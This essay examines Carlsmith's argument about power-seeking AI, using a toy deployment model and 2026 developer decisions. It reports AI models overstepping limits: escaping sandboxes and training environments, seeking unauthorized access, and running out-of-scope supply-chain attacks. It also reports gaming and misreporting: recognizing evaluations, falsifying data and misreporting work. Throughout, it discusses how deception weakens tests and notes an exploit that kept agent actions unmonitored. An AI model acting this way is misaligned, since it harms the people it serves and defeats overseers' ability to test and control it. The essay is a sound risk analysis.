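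In the three-premise version of his argument, Carlsmith gives 35% to the claim that practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. He gives it 40% in premise 3 of the longer version, which assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Together with his 80% for premise 2, these figures imply that he would give the claim about 15% without those incentives, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. So if APS systems aren't very useful, the argument loses both premise 2 and most of its reason to expect that anyone will want the unsafe ones.

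Recent products make the part of premise 2 about planning look stronger than it did in 2021. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that could work toward an objective for a long time through repeated attempts. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out. OpenAI attributes both the good work and the escape attempts to the same persistence. This is the company's explanation of one model, and it doesn't show whether developers could keep the useful persistence without the escape attempts. But if customers will pay for an agent that doesn't give up, developers have a strong reason to build one.

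### Nobody flies in unsafe planes

Carlsmith raises the natural objection that people don't use unsafe technology. If we couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we wouldn't see frequent deaths in plane crashes, because people wouldn't fly. If developers had trouble giving house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect companies to have trouble selling the robots, rather than expect the robots to kill a lot of cats. In 2021, he thought self-driving cars would probably be quite safe by the time they were common, and maybe too safe, since it might have been better to replace human drivers earlier.

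Failure is also expensive. Carlsmith cites estimates that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. With a more dangerous technology, the people in charge also have to worry about their own safety. Everyone who works on a doomsday virus, for example, has a strong reason to make sure it never gets out. On this view, almost no one would want to release a system that will try to take power from its owners.

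Carlsmith accepts most of this, and he thinks even careless developers will test their systems a lot. But this caution only rules out misaligned systems whose faults show up in testing or make them less useful. People would quickly notice a plane that crashed on one flight in ten, but an AI agent that sought power only in situations that hadn't come up yet could have excellent test results and many satisfied customers.

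### How the decision works

Carlsmith uses a simple model to examine how someone could end up releasing a misaligned system. In it, a group of decision-makers has a system that is practically PS-misaligned, though they may not know it. They can release it, test it more, retrain it or scrap it.

People deciding whether to deploy a system start with a belief about whether it is aligned. The accuracy of that belief depends on how hard they have looked for misalignment, how good their tests are, whether the test situations resemble those in use, whether the system has been deceiving them, how much experience they have with alignment problems, and how well they reason in general.

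If the system is aligned, the people deciding whether to deploy it could expect profit, prestige, power for their company or country, cures for diseases, and a lead over competitors. If it is misaligned, they might still make money from it for a while, and they might expect to contain any power-seeking or expect it to happen only rarely. The risks are lawsuits, regulation, damage to their reputation, and harm to themselves, their families, and everyone else. They weight each outcome by how likely they think it is and compare the total with their alternatives.

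Carlsmith doesn't write a formula, but the idea is that they will release the system if

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (*M* − *C*) > *W*

where *p* is their probability that it is misaligned, *A* is what they gain if it is aligned, *M* is what they gain if it isn't, *C* is what misalignment costs them, and *W* is the value of their best alternative. Suppose, with invented figures in billions of dollars, that *A* = 10, *M* = 4, *C* = 50 and *W* = 2. They will release the system if they think there is less than about a 14% chance that it is misaligned. If they expected the misbehavior to cost them only $1 billion, they would release it even if they were certain it was misaligned, since 4 − 1 is more than 2.

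People don't really decide this way, and Carlsmith calls it a toy model, but it is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. Developers might release a misaligned system because they underestimate *p*, or because their costs and benefits make a fairly high *p* acceptable. Better tests would help in the first case but might not in the second.

### Four things that make release more likely

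Carlsmith picks out four risk factors. The first is that most of the harm could fall on other people. A company that emits carbon doesn't pay for most of the damage, and a company that releases a dangerous AI system might not either. If the decision-makers in the example counted $1 trillion of harm to everyone instead of $50 billion to themselves, they would release the system only if they thought the chance of misalignment was below about 0.8%. Counting the benefits to society that the company couldn't charge for might raise that threshold. Carlsmith notes that the comparison with climate change is imperfect, because a really bad AI failure could hurt the decision-makers personally and soon. But each release might add only a little to the risk, and some people have always been willing to risk death for money, glory or their country.

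Competition makes this worse by making waiting more expensive. If a rival were about to release a similar system, and waiting would cost the company $4 billion instead of earning it $2 billion, the company would accept up to a 25% chance of misalignment. The rival might then cut its own testing to keep up. Carlsmith doesn't think such a race is inevitable. Drug companies also gain by being first, but they don't all compete to sell the least safe drugs, perhaps because regulation, lawsuits and the market limit how unsafe a drug can be.

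| The company's situation | It releases the system if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below |
|---|---|
| It counts only its own costs, and waiting is worth $2 billion | 14% |
| A rival is close, and waiting would cost it $4 billion | 25% |
| It counts $1 trillion of harm to everyone, and waiting is worth $2 billion | 0.8% |

The number of developers matters because it takes only one to release a dangerous system. If each of twenty developers independently had a 10% chance of doing so, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. The developers most likely to release one would be those who most overestimated their own system's safety. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Developers aren't independent, since they use similar methods, and if alignment were easy for one it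 would probably be easy for most. But he also worries that those who spend the least on safety will have more left to spend on capability, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

A system can also be very useful without being aligned. Carlsmith asks us to imagine that scientists have genetically engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns, but they don't care about helping people, and they would take power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks people would find it increasingly hard to leave them in the laboratory. In a pandemic, there would be enormous pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Candidates who didn't use them would lose elections to those who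 did. People would give them more and more influence, and eventually some of the chimpanzees would be in a position to gain by taking power.

This story uses chimpanzees much better than the popular comparison in which they stand for us, because here humans decide how to create and use the other species. It is persuasive about how strongly people would want to use the chimpanzees, but it leaves out the possibility that someone could breed equally clever chimpanzees that liked people. Most customers would presumably prefer those if they cost only slightly more. So the story works only if safe systems are much harder to build, as premise 3 claims. That is a fair assumption here because premise 4 assumes premise 3, but the story gives no reason to believe premise 3.

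Deception affects the decision through the probability *p*. A system that wanted its developers to release it would have reason to behave well in tests, to make people think they had solved the problem of AI deception, and to appeal to their concern about how they ought to treat it, whether or not that concern was justified.

Suppose the decision-makers think there is a 30% chance that a system is misaligned, and believe that their tests would catch 90% of misaligned systems. If the system passes, they should lower the chance to about 4%, and on the figures above they would release it. But if a misaligned system recognizes the tests half the time and then behaves well, the tests catch only 45%, and a pass should lower the chance only to about 19%. Had they known this, they would have kept testing. A misaligned system can therefore be released if it makes the tests somewhat less reliable than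 the decision-makers think they are.

### When developers held back

The events of 2026 are the first good evidence of how companies respond when their most advanced systems misbehave. People who expect companies to choose caution can point to several decisions that delayed developers and cost them money.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for what it does, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI also began monitoring more of its models' activity, which took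 roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it.

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, after a model in training got out through a configuration error. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the company resumed on October 1, after setting teams of its own agents to look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that these agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

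In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorization or how it reported its work to users. This is the kind of decision that the objection about unsafe planes predicts.

But these decisions were smaller sacrifices than they might seem. The two pauses in training lasted about two weeks and eleven days respectively, though OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the August slowdown, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model less than two months later. Both a company that would always put safety first and one that mainly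 wanted to avoid another embarrassing break-in would have paused for two weeks, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would wait for a year.

The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra matters too. An agent that exceeds its instructions and reports badly on what it did is annoying to customers as well as dangerous, so Astra was partly a worse product, and Carlsmith already expects developers to hold back systems like that. It would be much stronger evidence against him if a company distrusted its own tests enough to hold back a system that had passed them and that customers were eager to buy.

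Anthropic came closer to this in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It called the training delay a precaution rather than a response to a particular safety problem. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly, and they came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors were presumably hoping for new products. This is probably the best example of caution so far, but the company acted voluntarily and can reverse its decision.

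### When developers went ahead

OpenAI released a model in the same week that it first classified one as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Under its safety policy, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra in this category and said that only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it.

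The release was not obviously reckless. The "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, and a model that is very good at hacking could still be perfectly aligned. OpenAI had also tested Astra in a simulation of the benchmark that led to the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest tasks and leaving other systems within reach as bait. Astra never tried to get into those systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the real attack, tried in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

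However, Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found Astra substantially more likely than Sol to recognize that it was in an evaluation. So the zero in OpenAI's test may partly reflect Astra knowing it was being tested, though nobody has shown this. Astra also carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in a minority of cases where its task clearly didn't extend that far. It falsified data much less often than Sol, which is a real improvement. But decision-makers are most likely to set *p* too low when a good test result may partly depend on the model recognizing the test.

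OpenAI's release of Sol is an example of a developer relying on circumstances. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the public version of Sol may be practically PS-aligned most of the time, even though the same weights seek unauthorized access when the safeguards are off. The decision to release it may well be reasonable, but OpenAI is knowingly selling a model with a dangerous tendency and trusting that the tendency won't matter in use. In Carlsmith's model, decision-makers do this when they expect misbehavior to be rare or easy to contain.

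The rewards for going ahead were also very large. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra in its biggest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the company was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra is also at the Critical cyber level and is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use it, with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

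Anthropic's policy change in February is the clearest example of competitive pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The commitment is therefore weakest when the race is closest. There is a case for the change, since a careful developer that stops while others continue may only give the lead to less careful ones, though every developer can make the same argument.

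Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records goals it has completed or significantly changed. The company finished one, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, almost three months early. That work is useful, but it concerns people misusing the models, and a goal the company can revise constrains it less than a promise to stop would. By October, the company was planning a framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

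The same company therefore weakened its commitment to pause in February and paused releases in November. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects to its strategy of leading the industry to set an example, because trying to stay ahead encourages everyone else to go faster, and a company could set a good example from second place.

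OpenAI and Anthropic both talk a lot about safety, and both had just had public incidents, so they are probably more cautious than the average developer will be over the next few decades. Carlsmith worries about the number of developers mainly because of the least cautious ones, and we can't learn much about those from these two companies.

### What would change the estimates

Some observations would bear directly on Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 and 65% for premise 4.

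| If we saw that | Then we should |
|---|---|
| Taking planning or broad knowledge out of a model made it much less useful | Raise premise 2 |
| Teams of narrow systems, with people doing the planning, matched general agents at a similar cost | Lower premise 2 |
| Models that had passed their tests began seeking power in customers' hands, and developers kept selling them | Raise premise 4 |
| Developers dropped their safeguards whenever a rival overtook them | Raise premise 4 |
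| A company held back a popular, apparently well-behaved model for a year because it didn't trust the tests | Lower premise 4 |
| Independent testers had to confirm that developers had fixed their problems before training or release could go on | Lower premise 4 |

There is already some evidence on the last of these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said they hadn't verified this. Outsiders could look for problems, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for them to confirm the fixes.

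Premise 2 is easier to test than premise 4, because companies reveal what they find useful by what they build and sell. But strong sales of AI agents wouldn't prove premise 2, because it is about APS systems, and many of today's products may not qualify. For premise 4, the most informative cases will be those where safety and profit conflict for a long time, and there haven't been many yet.

### Whether good policy would refute the argument

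Policy can change whether a system is practically PS-aligned, because that depends on the inputs the system receives. Suppose a government required developers to keep certain agents off the internet and monitor everything they did. An agent might then never meet the inputs that would trigger misaligned power-seeking, which would make it practically PS-aligned with the same weights. If such rules were cheap and worked well, building practically PS-aligned systems wouldn't be much harder than building systems that aren't, and premise 3 would be false. The rules would not make the agent fully PS-aligned, so good policy could make premise 3 false more easily under Carlsmith's definition than if the premise were about full PS-alignment.

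It makes much less difference to the whole argument, because if premise 3 used full PS-alignment, the same rules would make premise 4 false instead.

Carlsmith also agrees that good policy could prevent the catastrophe, so pointing this out isn't much of an objection. His 65% for premise 4 already allows for regulation, market pressure and ordinary self-interest. To lower his estimate, someone has to argue that good policy is more likely, or would work better, than he assumed. Reducing premise 4 from 65% to 30% and leaving everything else alone would lower the overall estimate from about 5% to 2.4%. Amodei (2026) makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold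 back a model when something looks wrong.

People have sometimes held back from using a technology. Carlsmith mentions that accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have avoided cloning humans for ethical reasons. But human cloning did not offer profits on the scale that AI might. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international cooperation on AI and compares it with climate change, where large profits and shared costs have made agreement difficult.

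Policy also has to cover nearly every developer. If a law made fifteen of the twenty developers in the earlier example perfectly safe, there would still be a 41% chance that one of the other five released a dangerous system. That is much lower than 88%, but far from refuting the argument, and the law would have to keep working for decades.

Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up, in money or capability, to make its systems safe. OpenAI's monitoring is an example, since it takes computing power that a less careful rival could use for something else. A company that bears this tax alone falls behind a little each month, so it will always be tempted to stop. Amodei is now asking for mandatory testing by governments or independent organizations, and for risk assessments that cover models a company uses only internally. If every developer had to bear roughly the same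 tax, none would lose ground by doing so, which no company can bring about by pausing on its own.
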